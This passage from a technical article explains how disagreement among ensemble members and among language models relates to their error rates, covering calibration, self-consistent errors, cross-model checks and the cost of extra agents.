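The average prediction is 50% in the first three rows, but the members disagree only in the second and third. In the last row every measure is zero, even if the right answer is "no".

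The first row also shows why disagreement alone can be a poor way to choose which answers to check. The members agree perfectly, yet if they are calibrated, either answer has a 50% chance of being wrong. *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons* (Bernardino and Aparicio, 2026) simulated this choice for reviewers who can inspect 10% of a classifier's decisions. Ranking the decisions by disagreement caught 13 to 65 percentage points fewer of the errors than ranking them by total entropy, and it did worse in all 40 settings tested.

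In the simulation, each member receives a signal with shared ambiguity and private noise, which is larger on unusual inputs. When the private noise was six times as large on those inputs, the disadvantage of disagreement grew from 13 points with three members to 57 with fifty. Averaging more members cancels more of the private noise, so a larger share of the remaining error comes from the shared ambiguity, which moves all the members together and causes no disagreement.

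These results come from a simple statistical model, with no trained classifiers. The simulation also leaves out systematic shared errors. If every member were confident and wrong, ranking by total entropy would miss the error too.

### Estimating an error rate without an answer key

Disagreement can also be used to estimate how often a model is wrong overall. Two networks that each have a 10% error rate could disagree on anywhere from 0% to 20% of questions. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) reported in *Distributional Generalization* that two networks trained on separate data disagree about as often as each is wrong. Researchers could then estimate a network's error rate on unlabelled questions by training a second network and counting disagreements.

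Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues found in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (2021) that the result nearly holds even when both networks learn from the same data. They trained networks on 10,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard image collection. When only the starting weights differed, the average error rate was 33.7% and the average disagreement rate was 30.7%. When the training data differed too, the rates were 33.6% and 34.8%.

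They also proved that the two rates are equal, on average over training runs, if the ensemble of all possible runs is calibrated. The ensemble's confidence in "yes" is here the share of runs that answer "yes". For yes-or-no questions the proof is short:

1. Take all the questions on which a share q of runs answers "yes". Two runs disagree if the first says "yes" and the second "no", or the reverse, which has probability q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q).
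2. If the ensemble is calibrated, the right answer is "yes" for a share q of these questions. On those, a run is wrong with probability 1 − q. On the rest, it is wrong with probability q.
3. The error rate is therefore q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q, the same as the disagreement rate. Since this holds for every value of q, it holds for all the questions together.

In a calibrated ensemble, the right answer is distributed like the answer from one more run. Two runs therefore disagree, on average, as often as one run is wrong, so their disagreement rate estimates the error rate without an answer key.

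The equality concerns the error rate of a single run, which can differ from that of a majority vote. When q is 80%, two runs disagree 32% of the time and a single run is wrong equally often, but the majority of a large ensemble is wrong only 20% of the time. The equality also doesn't identify which answers are wrong. Nakkiran and Bansal found that disagreement was higher than error on many individual images and lower on many others, and that these differences happened to cancel out overall.

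### The missing blind spot

The disagreement rate no longer matches the error rate if the agents share a blind spot. Suppose all members of an ensemble agree on 80% of yes-or-no questions, and on the other 20% each is independently right half the time. Two members then disagree on half of that 20%, or 10% of all questions. If every unanimous answer is right, each member is also wrong on 10% of all questions, so the disagreement rate equals the error rate.

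Now suppose a tenth of the unanimous answers are wrong. The error rate rises by 8 percentage points to 18%, but disagreement stays at 10%. The 8-point gap is the shared blind spot. The ensemble is no longer calibrated, because its confidence in the unanimous answers is 100% and only 90% of them are right.

We can write the same relationship in terms of the error correlation ρ. Two agents with an error rate of p disagree on a yes-or-no question when exactly one of them is wrong, so

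disagreement = 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ)

Two independent agents that are each wrong on 10% of questions would disagree on 18%, nearly twice the error rate. At this error rate, disagreement equals the error rate only when the correlation between the agents' errors is 0.44. At a correlation of 0.8, disagreement falls to 3.6%. In the trap panel, each agent is wrong 30% of the time, but two of them disagree only 17.5% of the time.

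Jiang and colleagues point out that their theorem also covers two answers sampled from a single calibrated model, which makes it relevant to language models. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) offers a theory of when a language model's sampled answers are calibrated, and one condition is that the questions resemble the model's training data.

Tuning that concentrates probability on one answer can break the equality without making the model less accurate. In the earlier example, the model is wrong half the time before and after tuning, but the rate at which two sampled answers disagree falls from 48% to 4%.

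### Calibration needs the labels it was meant to replace

Jiang and colleagues prove that the gap between disagreement and error can't exceed a particular measure of the ensemble's calibration error. In *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, Kirsch and Gal (2022) object that relying on calibration makes the method circular. Measuring calibration on new questions requires the right answers, and someone who has those can measure the error rate directly. Jiang and colleagues added this caveat to the final version of their paper.

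A developer can't safely measure calibration once and assume that it stays the same. Kirsch and Gal tested this with 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Calibration worsened as they included images that caused more disagreement, even among images like those used in training, so the guarantee is weakest where disagreement is highest. Calibration was worse overall on CINIC-10, which has the same categories but takes many of its pictures from another source.

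But the relationship between disagreement and error held up better than the theory meant to explain it. In the same experiment, the error rate rose almost linearly with disagreement, and the gap between them levelled off. Jiang and colleagues had also found that the equality still roughly held across many changes between photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. It failed in three cases for networks that started from pretrained weights, including when they learned from photographs and then classified sketches. Pretrained networks often fitted the equality better than networks with random starting weights, so a common base doesn't always make disagreement too low.

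Later work suggests that disagreement is more dependable for ranking models than for estimating their error rates. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested the method on two image collections where the calibration assumption clearly failed. Ranking the models by agreement still gave nearly the same order as ranking them by accuracy, with rank correlations of 0.979 and 0.926. This is possible because a blind spot that adds the same 8 points to every model's error rate makes every estimate wrong but doesn't change the models' order.

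### Do ensembles notice unfamiliar inputs?

One argument for ensembles is that training on the same data makes their members agree on inputs similar to that data, but nothing makes them agree on unfamiliar inputs. High disagreement would then be a sign that an input is unlike the training data.

In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) tested 13 ensembles of image classifiers on data like their training set and on changed data. The members disagreed more on the changed data, but each member was also less certain on it. Among images on which the individual members were equally uncertain, disagreement was nearly the same for both kinds of data. The extra disagreement therefore added little to what the members' own probabilities already showed.

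A larger single network could also provide much the same benefit as an ensemble. Abe and colleagues compared an ensemble of four ordinary networks with one wider network of similar overall performance. Both improved on a single ordinary network, mostly on the same images. Their improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on familiar data and 0.76 on changed data. Abe and colleagues still recommend ensembles for reliably improving predictions, but warn against treating the members' diversity as a measure of what the models don't know.

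The models in each ensemble in the disagreement test had the same architecture and training data, so the result doesn't rule out that disagreement between models with different training is a useful signal. It is still a reason to look at one model's own uncertainty before using several copies.

### What estimates of epistemic uncertainty leave out

Epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty due to missing knowledge, can come from sources other than a model's random seed. In *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, an early draft that they later replaced, Huang, Lam and Zhang (2021) divide it into three parts: the gap between the truth and the best model of the chosen type, the uncertainty from having one training set rather than another, and the uncertainty from the randomness of training. Averaging m networks trained on the same data divides the variance due to training randomness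 by m and leaves the other two parts unchanged.

*Position: Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Methods Are Fundamentally Incomplete* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) argues that the usual estimates of epistemic uncertainty omit bias altogether and often count it as noise instead. In many deep ensembles, each network predicts a value and how much outcomes vary around it. If it learns that variation from its own errors, it can't distinguish randomness from a systematic mistake. In the train example, the ensemble would estimate the noise at about 14 and the epistemic uncertainty at 1, when the true figures are 4 and 10.

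Jiménez and colleagues show this on an artificial curve that bends sharply with almost no noise on the left and is smooth but noisy on the right. Their networks failed to follow the bends, partly because of regularisation, a standard training technique that discourages overly complex solutions. On the left, the ensemble therefore gave a high estimate of noise and a low estimate of epistemic uncertainty, the reverse of the truth. A person who relied on these estimates would conclude that more data could not help, when the problem needed a better model.

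The defence of deep ensembles is that they capture most of the variance, even if they miss the bias. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Jain and Bates, 2025) compares the effect of changing the random seed with the effect of changing the training data, which it simulates by randomly reweighting the training examples. On CIFAR-10, with 25 networks trained on each of 25 reweighted datasets, changing the data had only 11% as much effect as changing the seed. The figure was 30% to 37% on two other large datasets, and 66% on a skin lesion dataset with only 900 training images. An ordinary deep ensemble closely tracked the effect of the seed, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.97.

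The two papers agree about what deep ensembles measure but disagree mainly about what matters. Jain and Bates prove that their estimator approaches the correct epistemic uncertainty as data accumulate, but they assume that some setting of the network's weights gives exactly the right probabilities, and that training would find it with enough data. They acknowledge that this may be unrealistic for deep networks. Where the assumption holds, an ensemble's spread is a good estimate of epistemic uncertainty. It fails when the models share a blind spot, and in that case the objection by Jiménez and colleagues matters more.

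Even the experiments that favour ensembles do not test for errors that come from a shared pretrained model. In the skin lesion task, every network used image features from one pretrained model, and in a task on news articles, every network started from the same pretrained language model. Changing the seed or reweighting the later training data would not reveal a mistake inherited from either pretrained model.

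Both papers' accounts of variance and bias can leave out errors in the training data. A model that reproduces a common mistake on the web has no bias relative to its data but is still wrong. Jiménez and colleagues treat a mismatch between the training data and the situation in which people use the model as a separate source of epistemic uncertainty. They advise treating any estimate of epistemic uncertainty as a lower bound and checking for bias separately, with labelled examples or an expert's judgment.

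### Learning from pairs of answers

Johnson and colleagues propose a way to detect ignorance that ensembles miss. In one of their tests, an ensemble trained on plenty of data converged on a confident wrong answer because its networks could not fit part of the pattern. Their method trains one model on pairs of independent answers to each question and gives it the first answer when it predicts the second. If the model's probabilities are already right, the first answer doesn't improve its prediction of the second.

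Suppose half of the coins that the model can't tell apart land heads 90% of the time and the other half 10%. The model gives the first toss a 50% chance of heads. If it lands heads, the coin is probably one that favours heads, and the chance that a second toss of the same coin also lands heads is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. Johnson and colleagues multiply the rise in the probability of heads by the original probability, which gives 0.5 × (0.82 − 0.5) = 0.16. This equals the average squared error in the model's probability, because each coin's true probability is 0.4 away from 0.5. If all the coins were fair, the first toss would not change the prediction and the result would be zero.

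The method worked on ambiguous images, artificial language tasks and a navigation task, but it needs two independent answers to each training question. Answers aren't independent if they come from two web pages that copied the same wrong date. Answers from two experts would be independent unless the experts share a misconception, which the model would then learn from both.

### When agents disagree but nobody is ignorant

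Disagreement can also overstate how much the agents don't know. If an agent asked to name a French river is equally likely to name any of four, two copies of it will differ 75% of the time, although every answer is right. Two judges may prefer different poems because they have different tastes. If a user asks when a bridge opened without saying whether to trains or to cars, two well-informed agents may give different years.

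*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) finds that measures of uncertainty for language models work best when lack of knowledge is the only source of uncertainty. When a question has several valid answers, the measures rise as if the model knew less. But when a question leaves out necessary details, models tend to settle on one interpretation and answer confidently, so the measures are lower than they are for wrong answers. If a question doesn't specify trains or cars and every agent assumes trains, the agents will agree, and a user who meant cars will get no warning.

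A given level of uncertainty means something different on ambiguous and unambiguous questions. An error predictor can allow for this by estimating how ambiguous a question is. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) trains one to do so, and its predictions improved on both kinds of question. Another option is to ask the model directly. In *Why Don't You Know?*, some models detected missing details better when they stated their confidence in words. An agent that notices two readings of a question can ask the user to choose one before anyone counts votes.

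## How well do agreement and disagreement predict errors in language models?

A developer who wants a person to check the most doubtful tenth of an agent's answers needs a score that tends to be higher when an answer is wrong. The score might measure how much the agent's answers to the same question vary, or how much they differ from other models' answers. Both kinds of score predict errors better than chance on most tests, but both can miss a mistake that every answer repeats.

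### How to score a warning

The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a random wrong answer has a higher warning score than a random right one, with ties counted as half. Suppose an agent gives two wrong answers, with scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three right ones, with scores of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The wrong answer has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of a wrong and a right answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and scoring every wrong answer above every right one gives 1.

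AUROC depends only on the order of the uncertainty scores, so it doesn't show how many errors remain after a user discards the doubtful answers. Researchers measure this with the error rate among the answers kept. If the user keeps the three answers with the lowest scores, one of the three is wrong, compared with two in five overall.

At the same AUROC, the error rate among unflagged answers can vary widely. Suppose a warning flags 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, which gives an AUROC of 0.70. If the model is wrong 10% of the time, about 5% of the unflagged answers are wrong. If it is wrong half the time, about 33% of the unflagged answers are wrong.

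### Errors that a model repeats every time

Self-consistency is the share of a model's repeated answers that match its most common one, so measuring it doesn't require a second model. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted the errors that this measure can't detect. They asked nine Qwen and Llama models science and trivia questions and compared each model's preferred answer with 15 randomly sampled ones. They called a wrong preferred answer a self-consistent error if all 15 samples matched it in meaning.

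Larger models made far fewer of the errors that varied between samples, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' errors.

The counts depend on the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly sampling favours the likeliest answer. At the default of 1, a model that assigns 80% probability to a wrong one-word answer and 20% to the right one would give the wrong answer in all 15 samples only 4% of the time. At 0.5, the setting Tan and colleagues used, it would do so 40% of the time. Some of their self-consistent errors would therefore have varied at a higher temperature.

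The researchers also tested how well existing methods detect self-consistent errors. Semantic entropy, which measures how widely the meanings of a model's answers spread, had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied, but 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. This gap follows largely from the definition, because answers that never vary get the lowest possible entropy. The drop for a method that compares no samples is more informative. When the researchers asked each model whether its own answer was true, the AUROC fell from 0.67–0.85 on errors that varied to 0.53–0.75 on self-consistent ones.

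### Fifty answers to each question

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers from three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Fifty-three participants in a graduate computer science course had collected the answers, sampling 50 each time they ran a question. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test with four options per question, and from AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.

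Agreement predicted correctness, but weakly. Across twelve combinations of model, prompt and test, the rank correlation between self-consistency and whether the most common answer was right ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. On the science questions, accepting only answers with at least 80% agreement had these effects:

| Model | Wrong on all questions | Questions with at least 80% agreement | Wrong on those questions |
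|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 48% | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning step by step | 42% | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52% | 77% | 48% |

The filter helped least for the largest model. Discarding 23% of GPT-4.1's answers for low agreement would have reduced the error rate only from 52% to 48%. GPT-4.1 repeated its answers more often than the mini version did, but was no more accurate. Ding suggests that post-training may have concentrated the model's probability on one answer, but did not test this.

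Different prompts often produced the same mistake. The participants wrote their own prompts, yet on 28% of the science questions GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for everyone who ran it. A few of these apparent mistakes may be errors in the answer key, since Ding found some questions that looked ambiguous or mislabelled.

### Why the spread of wrong answers matters

Agreement was a better predictor of correct answers on AIME (correlations of 0.31 to 0.59) than on the science test (0.20 to 0.38). One likely reason is that AIME has a thousand possible answers, so wrong answers are less likely to match than on a four-option question, which has only three wrong options.

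Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, derive a condition under which agreement proves an answer right. Suppose no single wrong answer accounts for more than half of a model's chance of being wrong. Then no wrong answer can have a probability above 50%, so any answer above 50% must be right. If the limit is a third, a probability above 33% is enough. But if all of the model's errors on a question are the same error, no level of agreement proves the answer right.

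In tests of three models on questions about charts, when a model's most common answer was wrong, that answer typically accounted for about 67% to 75% of the model's chance of being wrong, so the threshold would be high. Finding the threshold also requires questions with known answers.

With few samples, the share that give the most common answer tends to overstate agreement, because chance helps decide which answer is most common. A model evenly split between two answers will show 64% agreement on average over eight samples, rather than 50%. Khanbayov and Kurban point out that the share of pairs of answers that match doesn't have this bias.

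On multiple-choice questions, a model may also agree with itself because it favours a position in the list. Ding took 48 of the science questions, put the options in two new random orders and sampled 50 answers for each order. GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, and GPT-4.1's from 46% to 39%, though the margins of error are wide with so few questions. GPT-4.1 mini kept the same majority answer in every order on only 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 on 56%. Both models chose option D about 15% of the time, regardless of which answer was listed there.

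Sampling 50 answers with the options in one fixed order can't reveal this, because every sample has the same bias. A better test changes something that shouldn't affect the answer. Khanbayov and Kurban redrew each chart in eight styles and asked about each version once. For all three models, this gave more accurate majority answers and better warnings of errors than asking about one version eight times. On a multiple-choice test, a developer could reorder the options before each sample.

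### Newer models and models that reason

GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and is old by late 2026. Ding also tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 on 48 of the science questions, with ten samples each. Opus reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. For Sonnet, 20% of the high-agreement answers were wrong.

Ding concludes that the most consistent model was again not the most accurate, but the scores for Opus (58%) and Sonnet (63%) differ by only about two questions. The test is reasonable evidence that newer models still repeat mistakes confidently, but weak evidence that larger models do so more often. Ding could not control the temperature in these runs and warns against comparing the figures with those for GPT-4.1.

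Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) isolates the effect of this reasoning using two Qwen3 models that can run with or without it on the same weights. On five benchmarks, Althoubi measured how often two wrong answers to the same question matched. Reasoning raised this rate in all ten comparisons, by a median of 13 percentage points. For the smaller model on GPQA Diamond, the rate rose from 65% to 77%.

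Reasoning also made the models more accurate. On average, the share of questions on which more than half of the samples were wrong fell from 37% to 14%. A user therefore sees fewer errors, but repeated sampling is less likely to reveal those that remain. Reasoning can also change how other signals relate to accuracy. In the smaller model, a high probability for the final answer predicted a correct answer with reasoning off but a wrong one with reasoning on.

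### Comparing a model with other models

One model may not share an error that another makes repeatedly. Tan and colleagues took the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error every time and found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of them. This probably understates the overlap between comparable models, because the Llama model was much larger and its errors counted only if it also repeated them every time.

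Ding found more overlap. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 of the 46 science questions they both answered. They chose the same wrong option on 10 of those 15 (67%), compared with the 31% expected from how often each model chose each letter. The figures were 71% and 38% with Sonnet in place of Haiku, and 50% and 27% with Opus, though the Opus difference could be due to chance. Both models in a pair usually had high self-consistency on the errors they shared. The two studies also differ in format, since Tan's models wrote free answers and Ding's had only three wrong options to choose from.

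Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, combined the two kinds of warning. A program scores how similar two answers are in meaning, with 1 for identical. They then calculate:

- Aleatoric uncertainty = 1 − average similarity among the model's own answers
- Total uncertainty = 1 − average similarity between the model's answers and those of a set of comparison models
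- Epistemic uncertainty = total − aleatoric

Suppose a model always gives 1931 as the year a bridge opened, while the comparison models' answers are split evenly between 1931 and 1932. If different years have a similarity of 0, aleatoric uncertainty is 0, and total and epistemic uncertainty are both 0.5. If instead each model's answers, including the first's, are split evenly between the two years, aleatoric and total uncertainty are both 0.5 and epistemic uncertainty is 0. The recommended warning signal is total uncertainty, the average difference between the model's answers and the comparison models' answers.

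Hamidieh and colleagues compared ten samples from one model with two samples from each of five models on ten tasks. The models had 7 to 9 billion parameters and came from different developers. Across all tasks, the AUROC for predicting errors rose from 0.71 with one model to 0.75 with five. On HotpotQA, where questions require combining several facts, it rose from 0.58 to 0.73.

The gain came largely from detecting confident errors. Among the 5% of answers that varied least between samples, the wrong ones had clearly higher epistemic uncertainty than the right ones. Drawing more samples from the same model did not have this effect. In a separate comparison on trivia questions, going from 5 samples to 20 raised the average AUROC only from 0.74 to 0.77, while a single sample from each of the five models gave 0.89.

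These tests used only 100 questions per task. Total uncertainty also improved AUROC a lot on CoQA, but the models were right 93% to 97% of the time, so each AUROC depends on just three to seven errors. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions, AUROC rose only from 0.53 to 0.56, barely better than guessing. Hamidieh and colleagues attribute this to questions with several acceptable answers. Misconceptions shared by the models would have the same effect, and the results don't distinguish between the two explanations.

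### Do similar models give a weaker warning?

Hamidieh and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can understate uncertainty if all the models learned from similar data. They refer readers to an analysis of redundancy, but it measures only shared right answers, so it doesn't show what happens when models make the same mistake. For each task, they took the questions that at least one of two models got right and measured the share that both got right. Epistemic uncertainty predicted errors better on tasks where this overlap was higher, with a correlation of 0.72. They explain that models that get a question right give the same answer, while models that get it wrong usually give different ones.

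A more direct test replaced the comparison models with copies of the original model that had random noise added to their weights. Comparison with these copies sometimes predicted errors better than self-consistency did, but the overall gain was smaller than with models from other developers.

Tan and colleagues made a similar comparison using probes of models' internal activity. A probe on Qwen2.5-7B alone detected its self-consistent science errors with an AUROC of 0.825. Adding a probe on a second model, which read the same answer, gave these results:

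| Second model | About 3 billion parameters | About 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.836 | 0.869 |
| Llama | 0.845 | 0.879 |

Changing the model family added about 0.01, and choosing a much larger model added more than 0.03. This result comes from one model on one dataset, but it fits the evidence from pairs of judges, where accuracy mattered more than family.

### A second model's surprise

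A second model can provide a warning without writing its own answer. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, had a second model read the first one's answer and recorded the probability it gave each word or word fragment. Their measure, cross-model perplexity, is 1 divided by the geometric mean of those probabilities, so less probable answers have higher perplexity. If an answer has two fragments, to which the second model gives probabilities of 50% and 2%, the geometric mean is 10% and the perplexity is 10. If it gives both 90%, the perplexity is about 1.1. They also recorded cross-model entropy, which measures how uncertain the second model is at each position, regardless of which word the first model chose.

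They compared both with the first model's own entropy, using 14 or 15 pairs of small models on each test. The table gives average AUROC:

| Test | Own entropy | Second model's surprise | Second model's uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge) | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| TriviaQA with a passage to read | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| TriviaQA without a passage | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
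| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

On MMLU, the second model's surprise predicted the first model's errors better than the first model's entropy did in 12 of 15 pairs. For OLMo-7B, whose own entropy was no better than guessing, Qwen-7B's surprise had an AUROC of 0.90. On trivia questions, surprise was worse on average than the first model's entropy.

In the worst case, which used trivia questions that came with a passage, Qwen-7B's perplexity on Mistral-7B's answers predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.42, while Mistral's own entropy scored 0.85. Gorbett and Jana suggest that the two models had the same gaps in their knowledge. But Mistral's perplexity on its own answers, which involved no second model, scored even lower, at 0.30. The wording of the answers may therefore be part of the explanation, and Gorbett and Jana acknowledge that their measure can penalise a right answer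 for unexpected phrasing.

Having the second model answer the question and checking whether the two answers match takes more computing, but it predicted errors better on all four tests. On school mathematics, the average AUROC was 0.90. The comparison covered only pairs in which the second model was at least 5 points more accurate, and the gap was often far larger. In one pair, the first model was right 5% of the time and the second 90%. Comparing answers with a model that accurate is almost like checking them against an answer key, so the result is weak evidence of how well the method works with two equally capable models.

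### What agreement and disagreement prove

If two models give incompatible answers, at least one is wrong, however similar their training was. When the models agree, a user can't tell from the answers alone whether both are right or both are wrong, unless both models contradict themselves.

Bayes' rule shows how much agreement should change a user's mind. It multiplies the odds that the first model is wrong by a ratio:

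odds after agreement = odds before × P(agree if the first is wrong) / P(agree if the first is right)

Suppose two models answer a yes-or-no question, each with an error rate of p, and their errors have a correlation of ρ. The second model agrees with the first with probability p + ρ(1 − p) if the first is wrong, and 1 − p + ρp if the first is right. Agreement multiplies the odds that the first model is wrong by the ratio of these two probabilities. With an error rate of 20%, those odds are 1 to 4 before the second model answers. If the errors are independent, the ratio is 0.2/0.8, and agreement lowers the odds to 1 to 16. If the correlation is 0.5, the ratio is 0.6/0.9, and agreement lowers the odds only to 1 to 6.

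| Error correlation ρ | How often the models agree | Chance of error if they agree | Chance that the first is wrong if they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68% | 5.9% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 14.3% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 97% | 19.0% | 50% |
| 1 | 100% | 20% | They never disagree |

As the models' errors become more correlated, the models disagree less often, but a disagreement remains just as informative. Agreement becomes weaker evidence that an answer is correct, until an answer the models agree on has the same 20% chance of being wrong as an answer from one model alone.

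Disagreement also doesn't show which answer is wrong, and if the second model is weak, it is usually the one that's wrong. Suppose the first model is right 95% of the time, the second is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the first is wrong only 11% of the time. That is about twice its usual error rate, but a reviewer checking the first model's answers would still find no error in nearly nine out of ten disagreements.

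Agreement can be stronger evidence when a question has more than two possible answers, because two models that are both wrong may still choose different answers. If two independent models with 20% error rates spread their mistakes evenly over three wrong options, an answer they agree on is wrong only 2% of the time. But in the Colombian law test of Manrique and colleagues, failing models chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At that rate, an agreed answer would be wrong 5% of the time, almost as often as on a yes-or-no question.

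### Turning agreement into a probability

A developer can measure how well agreement predicts correct answers by collecting questions with known answers, grouping them by how much the models agreed, and counting how many answers in each group were right. If two models agreed on 200 questions and were right on 180 of those, an answer they agree on for a similar question has about a 90% chance of being right. With a sample of this size, the true figure could plausibly be from 85% to 93%.

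For scores that vary continuously, developers usually fit a smooth curve instead. Temperature scaling adjusts one number that makes all the probabilities more or less extreme, and Platt scaling adjusts two. Afrin and Shihab (2026) point out in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* that if the curve always rises, the answers stay in the same order and the AUROC doesn't change. Recalibration can show that, say, a tenth of the agreed answers are wrong, but it can't identify which ones.

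*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that repeated answers from one model can be better calibrated than answers from several models with less correlated errors, even though the mixed panel is more accurate.

The conversion may fail on a new kind of question because the models' error rate, the correlation between their errors, or both may change. Suppose a developer measures two models on questions where each is wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent. When the models agree, their answer is right 94% of the time. If the developer then uses them on questions where the error rate is the same but the correlation is 0.5, an agreed answer is right only 86% of the time, while the share of questions on which the models agree rises from 68% to 84%. To a developer without labels for the new questions, the rise in agreement would look like an improvement in accuracy.

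Afrin and Shihab tested how well recalibration transfers between tasks, using 13 judge models that each stated a probability that an answer was correct. They fitted corrections on one of eight tasks, such as mathematics or summarising, and applied them to another. In their main comparison, Platt scaling fitted on the old task did harm in 34% of cases, while temperature scaling fitted on 16 labelled answers from the new task did harm in 9%. Both the scaling method and the data differed, so the new labels may not explain the whole difference.

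They also prove that no method can guarantee calibration on a new task without labels or further assumptions. For example, two tasks could look identical until someone checks the answers, even if every agreed answer is right on one and only half are right on the other. A method would have to give agreed answers the same probability of being right on both tasks, and even the best choice, 75%, would be off by 25 percentage points on each.

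Calibration methods based on agreement sometimes work on questions unlike those they were trained on. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) uses a model's agreement with itself in place of labels. When the language of the questions changed, the method's average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.08, compared with 0.14 for the model's raw probabilities. But a variant of the method did worse than the raw probabilities when transferred between two sets of mathematics problems. Gorbett and colleagues' detector of false agreement also lost much of its accuracy on unfamiliar datasets.

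An escalation system typically shows people only the questions on which the models disagreed, so it gathers no evidence about how often agreed answers are wrong. To keep an estimate of that error rate current, a developer must also have people check a random sample of the agreed answers, and draw a new sample whenever the kind of question changes.

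## When is another agent worth its cost?

An extra agent is worth adding as long as the expected loss it prevents exceeds the loss it adds through computing expenses, delay and the time people spend on false alarms. The expected loss it prevents is the drop in the error rate multiplied by the loss from an error.

### Computing and delay

Developers measure computing in tokens, the words and word fragments that models read and write. A vote of nine similar agents uses about nine times as many tokens as one answer. Debate uses more because the agents also read each other's answers. If nine agents each read all nine answers, they read 81 answers per round, and eighteen agents would read 324.

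Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* reports that a single agent typically uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many. The multi-agent system therefore costs almost four times as much as the single agent. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* (2026) puts the difference between the two at 3 to 10 times for equivalent tasks, and advises developers to start with one agent. This advice is more credible because it runs against Anthropic's commercial interest in selling tokens.

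Checking can use more tokens than the work itself. *Tokenomics* (2026) found that code review used an average of 59.4% of the tokens when a team of agents worked on 30 software tasks. In *The Verifier Tax* (2026), adding planning and verification multiplied model calls by 1.6 to 2.2 and tokens by 2.0 to 2.8. Tokens rose more than calls because the planning and checking messages made each later call longer.

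Agents can work at the same time, but a vote has to wait for the slowest. If each agent has a 5% chance of being slow, a panel of nine has a 37% chance of including at least one slow agent. Running agents and tools in parallel rather than one after another cut the time Anthropic's research system needed for complex queries by up to 90%. Anthropic still warns that multi-agent systems often take longer overall than a single agent.

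### What nine agents buy

In the trap panel, every agent is wrong on a fifth of the questions, and each errs independently on 12.5% of the rest. For 1,000 questions, larger panels give these results:

| Agents | Error rate | Errors prevented, compared with the row above | Extra answers bought per error prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | | |
| 3 | 23.4% | 66 | 30 |
| 5 | 21.3% | 22 | 93 |
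| 9 | 20.2% | 11 | 368 |

The panels have odd sizes because a second vote on a yes-or-no question either confirms the first or creates a tie. If a coin toss breaks the tie, a two-agent panel is wrong exactly as often as a single agent.

Suppose each answer costs one cent. Going from one agent to three costs about 30 cents per error prevented, from three to five costs 93 cents, and from five to nine costs $3.68. If an error costs the user $1, five agents are worth paying for and nine are not. If an error costs $10, nine are worth paying for but eleven are not, because the last two would cost about $17 per error prevented. However much an error costs, agents beyond the ninth can prevent only two more errors per 1,000 questions, because the error rate never falls below 20%.

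A better model can get the same result more cheaply. A single model with half as many traps, and the same 12.5% error rate elsewhere, is wrong on 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.125 = 21.3% of questions. This matches the panel of five, so the better model is the better purchase if each answer costs less than five times as much as one from an original agent. A vote of three such models would be wrong on 13.9% of questions, a lower rate than any number of the original agents could achieve.

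Agents with different traps could also bring the error rate below 20%. For example, three agents might come from three pipelines and each have a 30% error rate. If half of each pipeline's traps are common to all three and the other half are its own, a majority vote is wrong on 19.6% of questions. These three agents do slightly better than nine from one pipeline. Pipelines that differ this much are hard to find, because knowing that two agents come from different developers tells you little about how many errors they share.

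### The price of a false alarm

Sending split votes to a person adds another cost. The next table shows what happens if a person who is always right reviews every split vote of a nine-agent panel:

| Per 1,000 questions | Reviews | Errors caught | Reviews per error caught | Reviews per error if chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trap panel | 560 | 2 | 280 | 5.0 |
| Panel with smooth difficulty | 452 | 185 | 2.4 | 3.5 |
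| Kohli's nine judges | 681 | 251 | 2.7 | 3.6 |

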